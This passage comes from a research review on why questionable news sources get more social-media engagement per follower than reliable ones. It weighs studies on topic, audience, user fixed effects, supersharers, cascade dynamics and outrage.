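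### Vaccine news in Italy

*Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues, 2023) examined a single topic, vaccines, in much more depth. It covered 353,530 posts about vaccines by 682 Italian news sources on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between 2016 and 2021, a period that included both the fight over compulsory childhood vaccination and the arrival of Covid vaccines. Fact-checkers' lists marked 161 of the sources as questionable, and the researchers counted the rest as reliable.

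They measured each outlet's engagement as

E = I / (C · F).

*I* is the number of likes, shares, comments and other interactions on the outlet's posts about one type of event, *C* is the number of those posts, and *F* is the average number of followers of its accounts over the period. An outlet with 50,000 followers that got 20,000 interactions on 100 posts about side effects would have an *E* of 0.004, or 4 interactions per post per 1,000 followers. Galeazzi and colleagues calculated *E* separately for adverse events (such as side effects), neutral events and positive events.

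To measure slant, they trained a language model on hand-labelled examples to sort posts into anti-vaccine, neutral and pro-vaccine. They then gave each outlet a position *x* on a line where −1 is anti-vaccine, 0 is neutral and 1 is pro-vaccine. They modelled the expected number of posts an outlet publishes with stance *z* about a given type of event as e^(α − |x − z|), which falls as the stance gets further from the outlet's own. For example, an outlet at −1 is expected to publish about seven times as many anti-vaccine posts as pro-vaccine ones. α reflects how much the outlet writes about that type of event, regardless of stance. Comparing an outlet's α for adverse events with its α for positive ones shows whether it picks mostly bad or mostly good news about vaccines.

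Engagement was lowest for moderate outlets and higher for strongly slanted ones on either side, forming a U shape. Outlets that covered mainly one type of event also tended to get more engagement than balanced ones. The U is lopsided, and Galeazzi and colleagues attribute this mostly to questionable sources, which lean against vaccines and get more engagement for their size.

That lead depends on dividing interactions by followers. The published totals work out to about 245 interactions per post for questionable sources and 273 for reliable ones.

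This is good evidence of a gap on one very sensitive topic, but it can't show that the gap is wider there than elsewhere, because every post in the collection is about vaccines. The U shape also may not be specific to vaccines. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which looked at news links in general, reported results consistent with that shape, including a split among conservative users between moderate sources and more extreme ones.

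### Brexit, Covid and vaccines on Twitter

On Twitter, reliable outlets usually got more engagement on sensitive topics. *News and Misinformation Consumption in Europe* (Baqir, Galeazzi and Zollo, 2023) covers 874 news outlets in France, Germany, Italy and the UK, split into reliable and questionable at NewsGuard's threshold of 60 points. The researchers picked the subject that dominated each year in all four countries: Brexit in 2019, the coronavirus in 2020 and Covid vaccines in 2021. They measured a tweet's engagement by adding up its likes, retweets, quotes and replies.

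Reliable sources typically received more interactions per tweet than questionable ones on all three topics, except in British tweets about vaccines and French tweets about the coronavirus. In Germany and Italy, questionable outlets had a noticeable share of the most successful tweets about Brexit, but not about the other topics.

Vaccines stand out in Britain and the coronavirus in France, whereas we would expect the same topics to stand out across countries if sensitivity generally widened the gap. Brexit was presumably most sensitive in Britain, but British questionable outlets weren't an exception on that topic. However, Baqir and colleagues didn't divide engagement by followers, so their figures favour large outlets. Among the same accounts, questionable outlets might well lead in engagement per follower, as questionable Italian sources did on vaccines.

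### The first weeks of Covid

The gap on a single topic can also vary widely between platforms. For *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) collected posts about the new virus from 1 January to 14 February 2020 and used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to label their links as questionable or reliable. Their coefficient of relative amplification, α (unrelated to the α in the vaccine model), is the average number of reactions to a post with a questionable link divided by the average for a post with a reliable link. An α above 1 means that questionable posts get more reactions on average.

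This is nearly the same measure as the engagement per link that can be calculated for the 2020 American election from the figures of Di Martino and colleagues, who also used Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. The two can therefore go side by side:

| Platform | Reactions per questionable post, Covid | Reactions per reliable post, Covid | α, Covid | Same ratio, 2020 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 | – |
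| Twitter | 15.1 | 15.6 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| Reddit | 22.7 | 40.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| YouTube | 14,000 | 39,000 | 0.35 | 3.3 |

Gab is a lightly moderated network whose users are mostly on the far right. Cinelli and colleagues put YouTube's α at about 10% in their text, but the averages in their table support 0.35.

The ratio is lower for the election than for Covid on Twitter and Reddit, but almost ten times as high on YouTube. The topic is unlikely to explain all of this, because the Reddit election data come from a single forum and Fox News has a large influence on YouTube's. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a topic has about the same gap on every platform.

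Cinelli and colleagues also plotted the running total of reactions to questionable posts against the running total for reliable ones. On each platform, the points fell close to a straight line, so the ratio seems to have stayed fairly steady as alarm about the outbreak spread worldwide. This is weak evidence, because running totals smooth out short-lived changes, but a gap that widened sharply as fear grew should have bent the line.

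A larger study of the following months found little advantage for the least credible sources. *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022) compared average shares per post for links of different credibility between March and May 2020. On Twitter and on Facebook pages, people shared links to government and academic sites most. In Facebook groups, people shared links to sources of middling credibility most, and shared even the least credible sources more than government and academic ones. These averages aren't adjusted for the size of the poster's audience, and health agencies have big audiences in a pandemic.

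### Turning to reliable news in a crisis

Researchers at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility track how much of the most popular news on Facebook and Twitter comes from "Iffy" sites, which often publish misinformation. In *COVID-19 Brought a Temporary Flight to Quality in the Public's Attention Allocation* (2020), the center reported that people paid more attention to mainstream sites and less to Iffy ones in the early days of the American lockdown. "Flight to quality" is a finance term for investors buying gold and other safe assets when markets are unstable.

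The same shift happened again two years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Park, Kumar and Resnick (2022), in *As Russia invades Ukraine, social media users “fly to quality”*, compared the week ending 14 February with the week ending 28 February. Iffy sites' share of engagement with the most popular links fell from 8.3% to 5.9% on Facebook and from 8.4% to 5.4% on Twitter.

On Twitter, the share first rose to 10.4% in the week when rumours of an invasion were spreading, but Ukraine probably had little to do with the rise. Stories about a possible war reached the lists of most popular links only around 21 February, at the end of that week. Until then, the popular Iffy stories were about mask mandates, Canadian truckers and the Trump-Russia investigation. The rise is therefore weak evidence that questionable sources do well while the facts are uncertain and badly once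 they are known.

Facebook and Twitter also began labelling Russian state media, and Facebook stopped recommending them. Park and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because just before the invasion the state broadcaster RT had only one article among the ten most popular Iffy links, and that article ranked 704th among all articles on Facebook. They suggest that people read partisan commentary partly as entertainment, and lose interest in it when they need to know what is happening.

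The Iffy sites' share of engagement could also have fallen because trustworthy sites published more articles about the war, even if each Iffy article got as much engagement as before. Unlike a site that mostly comments on American politics, a newspaper with correspondents in Kyiv can publish dozens of reports a day about a war. By 28 February, nearly all the most popular stories from trustworthy sites were about the invasion, while the Iffy sites had largely gone back to their usual subjects.

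The pandemic figures for whole countries are more mixed. *Quantifying the “infodemic”* (Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022) analysed 54 billion Facebook engagements with news outlets in the United States, Britain, France and Germany between 2017 and 2021. Trustworthy outlets gained most of the extra web traffic in 2020. On Facebook, they gained most of the extra engagement only in Britain, while both kinds of outlet benefited in the other three countries. The trade publication Press Gazette found that, among the top 100 English-language news sites, readership surged more at untrustworthy sites in 2020. The two findings may be compatible, since a small site can double its audience and still add fewer readers than a large one that grows by a tenth.

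People's choices about whom to follow also changed with events. In *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility*, Han, Turrini and colleagues (2025) tracked follower counts through more than 100 million Covid retweets from March 2020 to February 2023. Users who spread factual content gained followers in bursts around major events such as vaccine rollouts, while those who spread misleading content tended to grow faster in the quieter periods between.

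Measures that divide engagement by followers are harder to interpret during a crisis. If a reliable outlet gains many new followers who seldom react, its engagement per follower falls even though more people have chosen to hear from it. The gap could therefore appear to widen while the public is turning towards reliable news.

### Common falsehoods and engaging falsehoods

Health was the largest category of false or misleading posts in the second SIMODS measurement. It made up 42.8% of those that Science Feedback's fact-checkers found in their sample from October 2025. The war in Ukraine accounted for about 23%, national politics for 12%, migration for 7.7% and climate for 6.4%.

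These figures measure prevalence, meaning how much of the false material concerns each topic. They don't measure whether a false health post gets more reactions than a true one. Health could lead because people post about it more, or because more health posts matched the researchers' search terms (about 100 per language). Because Science Feedback sampled posts in proportion to their views, the figures partly reflect popularity, but they don't distinguish a few widely seen posts from many obscure ones. All five topics were on the list because they carry a high risk of misinformation, so there is no low-risk topic to compare them with.

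Much of the health material isn't especially heated, either. The most common misleading narrative in the sample was that diet and natural or folk remedies can treat major diseases, with claims such as "Lemon detoxifies the body". About 80% of Instagram's false posts were about health, against roughly half on Facebook, yet the SIMODS premium is much lower on Instagram. If questionable accounts had their greatest advantage on health, one would expect the premium to be higher on Instagram, although the platforms differ in many other ways.

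Links to questionable sources don't reliably become more common when a topic is more alarming, either. Broniatowski and colleagues compared Covid posts from spring 2020 with posts about other health topics from the same weeks of 2019. The Covid posts were 0.37 times as likely to link to sources the researchers rated "not credible". Platforms and news coverage also changed between the two years, so the topic may not fully explain the difference.

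### Comparing one topic with another

No published study seems to rank topics by the size of the engagement gap. The closest is the Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Racism, election overtake COVID-19 as "iffy" news on popular social sites*, from November 2020, which sorted the most popular links on Facebook and Twitter by subject. Iffy sites had the most success with stories about race, and reliable sites with stories about Covid. Among popular Iffy links, those about racism, protests and riots appeared nearly three times as often as those about Covid, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

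Both subjects were sensitive in 2020, but in different ways. Covid was a personal danger, and people needed practical information about it, while the protests were more obviously a political fight. The result fits the idea that questionable sources do better when a topic divides people than when it scares them. But it could also mean that Iffy sites published more about the protests. The center counted links that had already become popular, and without knowing how many stories each kind of site published on each topic, we can't tell how well a typical story did.

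Engagement may depend less on topic than one might expect. In *Characterizing Engagement Dynamics across Topics on Facebook*, Etta, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2022) followed 296 topics in ten categories, including health, politics, religion and sport, through about 57 million posts. They fitted a curve to the growth of each topic's engagement over time and compared every pair of categories. The steepness of the curve differed significantly in only one of the 45 pairs, and the time a topic took to reach half its total engagement differed in none. The balance of "love" and "angry" reactions differed in nine. These results make it a little less likely that engagement works differently on sensitive topics. They don't show whether the gap is wider there, because the study measured how engagement builds up rather than how much there is, and didn't separate reliable from questionable sources.

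The data for a better test may already exist. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts with news links from seven platforms in January 2024 and compared posts by the same person. They sorted the posts by topic and found that politics was the most common topic on every platform, but they reported the engagement gap only for all topics together. Running the same comparison within each topic would keep the poster, the engagement measure and the source ratings the same, and would show whether the gap is wider for articles about vaccines, for example, than for articles about the economy.

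## How much of the gap comes from the poster and the audience

Differences between posters and between their followers probably explain much of the gap in engagement per follower. When the same person posted links to both questionable and reliable sources, the lowest-rated sites got only about 7% more engagement than the highest-rated ones. That figure doesn't apply to every audience, because accurate content seems to get more reactions from some audiences and fewer from others.

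### Identical posts, different followers

Suppose two outlets post the same weather forecast. One has 10,000 followers, and 300 of them like everything it posts. The other has a million followers, and 3,000 of them like everything it posts. The small outlet gets 30 likes per 1,000 followers and the large one gets 3, so identical posts differ tenfold in likes per follower.

Engagement per follower depends on how readily an account's followers react to posts in general and how appealing its own posts are. A tenfold ratio could mean that the followers are ten times as responsive, that the posts are ten times as appealing, or some mixture, such as followers who are five times as responsive and posts that are twice as appealing. To separate the two, researchers need cases where much the same audience could see both kinds of content. Collecting more posts from the same outlets doesn't help, because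 each outlet mostly shows its posts to its own followers.

People who share questionable news differ from other people in how many followers they have and how often they post. Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-access online social media metrics can effectively identify misinformation sharing users*, sorted 1.67 million Twitter users by the credibility of the news sites they had linked to. The median user in the least credible group had 1,635 followers and posted about 3 times a day, compared with 1,155 followers and 1.8 posts a day in the most credible group. Among the news accounts in the SIMODS sample, by contrast, the questionable ones have fewer followers, so a correction for audience size that works for news outlets may not work for the people who share their articles.

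### Comparing posts by the same person

Mosleh and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing posts by the same person. They used nearly 11 million posts from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. GETTR and LinkedIn had few posts, so the researchers extended the collection period for those two platforms beyond January 2024.

They scored each post by the site it linked to, using Lin and colleagues' merged ratings, which run from 0 to 1. Rounded to the nearest quarter, Infowars scores 0, Breitbart 0.25, Fox News 0.5, the New York Times 0.75 and Reuters 1. Because the scale is continuous, the result doesn't depend on whether a huge outlet like Fox News is classed as questionable or reliable.

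For each platform, Mosleh and colleagues then fitted a regression that can be written as

log₁₀(engagement + 1) = αᵢ + β × quality + ε.

Engagement is the post's likes plus its reshares, and quality is the rating of the linked site. The term αᵢ is the baseline for user *i*, β is the association between quality and engagement, and ε is everything else that affects the post. (Adding 1 is necessary because zero has no logarithm.)

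The αᵢ terms are the user fixed effects. If one person's following is ten times as large as another's and just as responsive, each of their posts gets about ten times as many reactions, which adds about 1 to the logarithm. That person's αᵢ absorbs the 1, so it can't affect β. αᵢ also absorbs a talent for catchy wording, a habit of posting at busy times, and anything else that stays the same across a person's posts. The regression therefore tests whether people get more engagement than they usually do when they link to a worse site than they usually do.

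An invented example shows how much this can matter. Anna and Ben have the same number of followers, but Anna's are much keener:

| | Questionable links | Reactions to each | Reliable links | Reactions to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 1,070 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ben | 1 | 107 | 9 | 100 |

Across all the posts, questionable links average 974 reactions and reliable ones 190, about five times as many. But Anna and Ben each get only 7% more reactions to their questionable links than to their reliable ones. The rest of the gap exists because the one whose followers react more also posts most of the questionable links.

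In the real data, β was negative on all seven platforms, so people got more engagement when they linked to lower-quality sites. Averaged across platforms, it was −0.011 (standard error 0.002). Mosleh and colleagues had standardised the variables, so engagement (on the log scale) was 0.011 standard deviations lower when quality was one standard deviation higher. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but quality is a very weak predictor of how any one post will do. Adjusting for the site's political leaning changed β only to −0.013.

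The 7% figure means that someone who usually gets 100 reactions when linking to the best-rated sites would get about 107 when linking to the worst-rated ones. Mosleh and colleagues describe the variation between platforms as not statistically significant. That holds after adjusting for politics (p = 0.13) but is borderline without the adjustment (p = 0.044), so the direction of the effect is more certain than whether its size is the same on every platform.

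Much of the difference comes from weak engagement with a few famous newspapers and agencies, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Reuters, rather than from unusually strong engagement with questionable sites. The association remained when the researchers controlled for paywalls, so paywalls don't explain it. The SIMODS figures show a similar pattern on X, TikTok and Instagram, where professional news accounts also get less engagement than accounts that are neither reliable nor questionable.

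Reliable news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted it much more often. If people share ten reliable links for every questionable one, and each questionable link gets 7% more engagement, reliable sources still get more than nine times as much in total. The imbalance in sharing can be much greater. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that Bluesky users shared high-credibility sites 125 times as often as low-credibility ones on an average day. Li and Gao report that high-credibility tweets also draw more total engagement on X.

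### Feeds without engagement ranking

Mosleh and colleagues found that the association between questionable sources and higher engagement was particularly strong on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that shows posts in chronological order. A like can push a post up other people's feeds on X but not on Mastodon, so the 7% gap should have disappeared there if it came entirely from rankers that favour questionable links. The researchers found a similar pattern on the messaging app Telegram, where they compared posts within each of 8,599 channels.

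This is good evidence that the gap can arise without engagement ranking, and Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer something about the lower-quality links. Rankers could still add to the gap on other platforms. Mastodon's users and the news they share lean left, and they may react differently from X users for reasons unrelated to the feed. Popular posts can also spread through chronological feeds, because each reshare puts the post in front of the resharer's followers, who can like and reshare it. A small difference in appeal can therefore grow into a larger difference in engagement even on Mastodon.

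### What the fixed effects leave in

User fixed effects remove a person's average engagement, but the same person's posts can still reach different people. Someone's followers may include a few political enthusiasts who react to every Infowars link and a larger number of old colleagues who glance at Reuters links without reacting. The Infowars links would then get more engagement because of which followers cared about each link, and a different set of followers could engage more with the Reuters links.

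The person may also present the links differently, for example by adding an angry comment to one and nothing to the other. A platform's algorithm may also treat two links from the same account differently. On X, the only platform with view counts, quality was also negatively associated with views, but only a fifth as strongly as with engagement, so extra views don't fully explain the extra engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X may limit the reach of low-quality links, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers.

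Most of the SIMODS premium on X seems to come from reach, with questionable accounts getting about five times as many views per follower. But the same person's questionable links got only slightly more views than their reliable ones, so the large difference in reach probably has more to do with the accounts than with the reliability of the sites they link to. This is only a rough inference because the two samples are very different.

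The 7% gap is small enough that the choice of which reactions to count could also matter. Mosleh and colleagues counted likes and reshares but not replies. Li and Gao found that reliable tweets on X get more replies than questionable ones with the same total engagement, so leaving out replies may slightly favour questionable links.

The estimate also depends on an unusual group, people who link to sites of differing quality. Posts by someone who links only to sites of the same quality can't help estimate β, because there is no difference between them to compare. Han and colleagues found that users who took part in retweets about Covid were rarely involved with both factual and misleading content. The most committed sharers of questionable news, and their followers, may therefore have little influence on the 7%.

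People who link to several respectable sites of slightly different quality also count, but less. A person's weight in the regression depends on the squared distance between each link's quality and that person's average. Someone who alternates between Infowars and Reuters counts 16 times as much per post as someone who alternates between the New York Times and Reuters. But if far more people alternate between respectable sites, the estimate could still depend substantially on differences among reputable outlets.

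Finally, the size of a person's following depends partly on what they post. Han and colleagues reproduced many of the differences in how fast users gained followers using only the pattern of retweets, which suggests that engagement with a post helps its author gain followers. If someone builds a large, devoted audience by posting conspiracy theories for years, fixed effects count all the resulting engagement as part of that person's baseline, including the part their earlier posts earned. The 7% therefore measures the advantage of one more questionable link and excludes whatever a person gains over time from a reputation for posting them.

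### Seven per cent and tenfold

On X, questionable accounts in the SIMODS sample get roughly ten times as much engagement per follower as reliable ones. Subtracting the 7% content effect from this gap would not give the share due to posters and audiences, because ratios multiply. If a tenfold gap included a content effect of 1.07, the remaining factor would be about 9.3, since 1.07 × 9.3 is roughly 10.

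Even that division would work only if both numbers described the same posts, and they don't. SIMODS averages all the posts of selected news and opinion accounts in four European countries, and it counts comments. Mosleh and colleagues studied links shared by anyone, most of them almost two years earlier. Their data exclude false claims posted without a link to a rated site.

Logarithms also make a difference, because they reduce the influence of viral posts. Suppose 100 reliable posts get 9 reactions each, while 99 of 100 questionable posts get 9 reactions and one gets 99,999. The questionable posts have 112 times as many reactions on average. On a log scale where the reliable posts average 1, the questionable posts average 1.04, an advantage of only about 10%. A gap that comes from a few viral posts can therefore look huge in a study that uses simple averages and very small in one that uses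 logarithms.

If questionable links were ten times as appealing to everyone, people who post both kinds would get far more engagement on their questionable links, but they typically don't. A person who replaced their Reuters links with Infowars links would probably not get close to ten times the engagement. This comparison doesn't rule out a much larger effect among devoted followers of questionable outlets, who may rarely see a Reuters link.

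### Accuracy and engagement at different sites

Content may not have a single effect on engagement that can be separated from the audience's effect. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, the final version of *The Game Theory of Fake News*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a site's more accurate stories get more engagement than its less accurate ones. They looked up Facebook engagement for the 1,000 stories, 25 from each site, whose headlines American readers had rated.

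They calculated the correlation between perceived accuracy and the logarithm of engagement separately for each site. Like the user fixed effects, this removes differences in overall following, because it compares a site's stories only with one another. The average correlation was +0.13 at mainstream sites, where stories that seemed more accurate tended to get more engagement, and −0.11 at misinformation sites, where they tended to get less. Both results are statistically significant, but correlations this small account for less than 2% of the variation in engagement.

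The difference is also gradual. In an earlier version of the paper, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared how much people trust each site with the correlation between accuracy and engagement at that site. Accuracy tended to go with higher engagement at more trusted sites, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the correlation across sites.

Stewart and colleagues recruited 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. These users said they would be more willing to click on and share headlines they thought were accurate, and the association was strong for sharing (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). A survey of 511 members of the public gave similar results, including among the 124 who regularly used misinformation sites. These findings are evidence against the most obvious explanation for the gap, that readers of misinformation sites prefer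 dubious stories.

Stewart and colleagues explain the contradiction with a model in which a site chooses its next story according to how readers responded to the last one. A site that wants to spread false stories does best by publishing more of them when engagement is high and switching to true ones when it is low. Suppose readers are indifferent to accuracy, and every story gets 10 reactions in a good week and 2 in a bad week. If the site publishes 8 false stories and 2 true ones in a good week, and the reverse in a bad week, false stories average 8.4 reactions and true ones 3.6. In the model, false stories can get more engagement even when readers prefer the truth, as long as readers don't pay close attention.

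The model fits the data, but a snapshot of 25 stories per site doesn't show that real sites behave this way. What people say they would share may also differ from what they do share. A headline that looks absurd to the average American may seem plausible to the site's regular readers, who would then be reacting to what they believe is accurate. But the sharers also preferred headlines that professional fact-checkers had judged accurate, which counts against this explanation.

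Whichever explanation is right, a model could learn opposite lessons about accuracy from the two kinds of site, much as it could about left-leaning news from Reddit and YouTube. Other studies also show that a label's effect depends on the audience. Edelson and colleagues found that questionable Facebook pages got more engagement per follower than other pages in their political group if they were Far Left, Slightly Right or Far Right, but less if they were Slightly Left or Center.

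The effect of political leaning depends even more clearly on the audience. In data from seven platforms, Mosleh and colleagues found that the same person's conservative links got more engagement on platforms where most news was conservative, and their liberal links got more where most news was liberal. That makes it surprising that lower-quality links got slightly more engagement on all seven. But their study rated whole outlets and Stewart and colleagues rated individual headlines, so both results can be true. A person's links to a questionable site may get more reactions than their links to Reuters, even if the site's least accurate stories aren't the ones that do well with their followers.

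### A small number of very active users

Very few people produce most of the engagement with questionable sources. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered American voters on the site during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the tweets that linked to fake news sources. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 0.1% of users had shared nearly 80% of the fake news.

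A small minority also shares most of the reliable political news, though it is larger than the minority that shares most of the questionable news. In the 2020 panel, 11,199 people, or 1.7%, shared 80% of the reliable political news. About three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, so supersharers were mostly reacting to other people's posts. Their average age was 58, and they seem to have retweeted very persistently by hand, since Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of automation.

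Relative to their number of followers, supersharers also had more people in the panel reply to, retweet or quote them than any comparison group did. This would happen if questionable news has small, devoted followings, but also if the posts themselves were more appealing. Supersharers averaged 15.9 links to political news a day, of which only 2.8 went to fake news sources. An analysis of their posts could therefore compare how the same followers react to those links and to the rest.

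The engagement people receive is similarly concentrated. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used tweets from January and February 2020 to identify the accounts whose links to low-credibility sites got the most retweets. Over the next eight months, the top ten accounts received more than 34% of all retweets of such content, and the top thousand more than 70%. Including or missing a few of these accounts could greatly change the average in a study of questionable accounts.

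On both Facebook and Bluesky, a small share of accounts posts most of the questionable content. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the 2020 election. About 1% of users made most of the misinformation reshares, González-Bailón told the Annenberg School for Communication. Misinformation spread mainly through long chains of individual users, while most other content spread from pages with large followings. Facebook's penalties for repeated misinformation applied mainly to pages and groups, which probably explains part of the difference. On Bluesky, ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sources, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*.

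A small group of users produces much of the engagement on Facebook, even when questionable sources aren't singled out. Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis studied 52 million users and found that the most active 3% produced 52% of the likes, shares, comments and other reactions, according to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. On average, these users reacted about 35 times as often as the others. A reward that pooled everyone's reactions would give them the same outsized influence. Many of them frequently spread misinformation or called for political violence, so their tastes may be a poor guide to what other people want.

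## Which features of the content draw engagement

Moral outrage and slanted wording seem to attract engagement whether a story is true or false. False stories have spread further than true ones on Twitter, but they also tend to be more novel and provoke more disgust. Experiments that separate falsity from style provide little evidence that being false makes people share a story more.

### True and false rumours on Twitter

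*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known evidence that false stories spread further than true ones. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced stories that six fact-checking organisations had ruled on through Twitter, from its launch in 2006 to 2017. They counted each independent tweet of a story, together with its retweets, as one "cascade". About 3 million people took part in the roughly 126,000 cascades, though these concerned only about 2,400 stories, according to Science News.

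True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large followings don't explain the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

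That figure is ten times Mosleh and colleagues' 7%, but it comes from comparing true and false claims, not one person's links to better and worse websites. A few measured traits also can't account for every difference between posters. Most of the accurate news is missing from the Twitter data because fact-checkers don't check routine stories, such as reports of council meetings.

Fact-checkers might also have picked unusually viral falsehoods. To test this, three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that the fact-checkers hadn't covered, and the results were nearly identical. Removing automated accounts didn't change the main conclusions either.

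Vosoughi and colleagues thought novelty might explain the difference. They took about 5,000 users who had spread rumours and sampled tweets that each had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. Software described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. One of their measures of novelty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two such mixtures:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Here *pᵢ* is the weight of topic *i* in the rumour and *qᵢ* is its weight in the earlier tweets. *D* is zero if the mixtures are identical and large if the rumour concentrates on topics the user had rarely seen. False rumours were more novel on this measure and on two others. Replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

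The measure captures new topics better than new claims. A false report that a famous politician has died would not score as very novel for someone who reads about that politician every day. Vosoughi and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't claim novelty causes retweets. The false rumours were both more novel and more disgusting, so it is hard to tell from these data which quality people were responding to.

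### Cascades of the same size

False cascades were also deeper, with longer chains of people passing the story on, and broader, with more people at the same step of the chain. Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader, so these differences don't show on their own that falsehoods spread in a different way from the truth. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared false cascades with true cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The same method still found differences in shape between cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news, so it can detect such differences where they exist.

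Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains the result with a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose that the next thing to happen in a cascade is either that someone passes the story on, with probability *q*, or that someone loses interest, with probability 1 − *q*. A cascade of four people needs exactly three passings-on and four losses of interest, so the probability of any particular sequence contains the factor

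q³(1 − q)⁴.

A more infectious story has a higher *q*, which makes large cascades more common. But raising *q* changes the probability of every four-person cascade by the same factor, whether the people form a chain or one person passes the story to the other three, so it can't make chains more common among cascades of that size. The matching shapes are what one would expect if true and false stories spread in the same way but false ones are more infectious.

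So the remaining claim is that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach, say, 100 people. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander concludes that restraining accounts with big followings, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally.

The surviving claim is also based on better data, because researchers can count the people in a cascade without inferring who passed the story to whom. Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer the path a story took, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

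A small difference in how infectious stories are can produce a large difference in how many people share them. If each person who shares a story prompts 0.8 further shares on average, the average cascade includes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sharers. At 0.9, it includes 10. An eighth more infectiousness doubles the cascade, so total retweets can make false stories look much more appealing than they are to the individual reader. Infectiousness also depends partly on who sees the story.

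People don't always share false content more than true content. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers in the Diffusion of Vaccine Misinformation* (2025) found that users of a Taiwanese forum reposted true and misinforming threads about equally, 2.39 and 2.33 times on average. In a regression that split the misinformation into types, users reposted propaganda about twice as often as true information, and disinformation about half as often. If falsity alone drew reposts, users should have reposted both types more often than true information.

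### Outrage

Moral outrage is a mixture of anger and disgust at something people see as morally wrong. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) counted angry reactions to about a million Facebook links and used software to detect outrage in replies to about 44,500 tweets. They classified the links by their sources' ratings.

Links to questionable sources provoked more outrage than links to reliable ones in all eight datasets. To check whether the audience explained the difference, the researchers compared questionable and reliable links posted by the same users. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were still 1.57 times as high for the questionable links. The gap also appeared for articles posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to stir up discord in American politics and presumably chose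 both kinds of link to provoke.

Tweets that met with outrage were also retweeted more, about 2.4 to 10 times as often if they linked to reliable sources and 3.3 to 9 times as often if they linked to questionable ones, depending on the dataset. The association was stronger for questionable sources in two datasets and for reliable sources in the third. Sharing may cause some of the outrage, though, because a widely shared tweet reaches more people who might be angered by it. People may also be angry at an article because it is misleading, and McLoughlin and colleagues note that an algorithm could still promote it because of that anger.

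Their experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. It asked 730 Americans how likely they would be to share headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true or false. Half of the 20 headlines each person saw were outrageous, according to an earlier test, and half weren't. The main results were:

| Effect on willingness to share | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
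| High instead of low outrage | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.40 |
| Difference between true and false headlines | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.07 |
| Difference in the effect of outrage between true and false headlines | −0.002 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

Outrage made people more willing to share headlines, and falsity made no clear difference. The best estimate is that outrage increases willingness to share true and false headlines equally, but the interval around that estimate is wider than the effect of outrage itself, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference between the two.

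A separate group of 745 people rated how accurate the headlines were. On average, they could tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they did so. Outrage seems to encourage sharing without making a story more believable. On Facebook, people more often shared links without opening them when the links had more angry reactions, but this was also true of the other emotional reactions.

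### Slanted wording in mainstream headlines

Reputable newspapers also use emotional and one-sided language. Verma and Jaidka (2024), in *The MediaSpin Dataset*, studied 78,910 headlines that news outlets had edited after publication. One originally read "At Auction, Vehicles With Fatal Flaws" and was changed to say that what readers didn't know "Could Kill You". About 93% of these headlines came from the Washington Post, Reuters and the New York Times, all rated highly credible in the dataset.

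The language model GPT-3.5 labelled the edits for 13 kinds of bias, which Verma and Jaidka sorted into two groups. "Subjective" bias includes sensationalism, loaded adjectives and opinion presented as fact. "Objective" bias includes slant, unsupported claims and leaving out the source of a claim. Two people checked 509 of the labels and agreed with about 85% of them.

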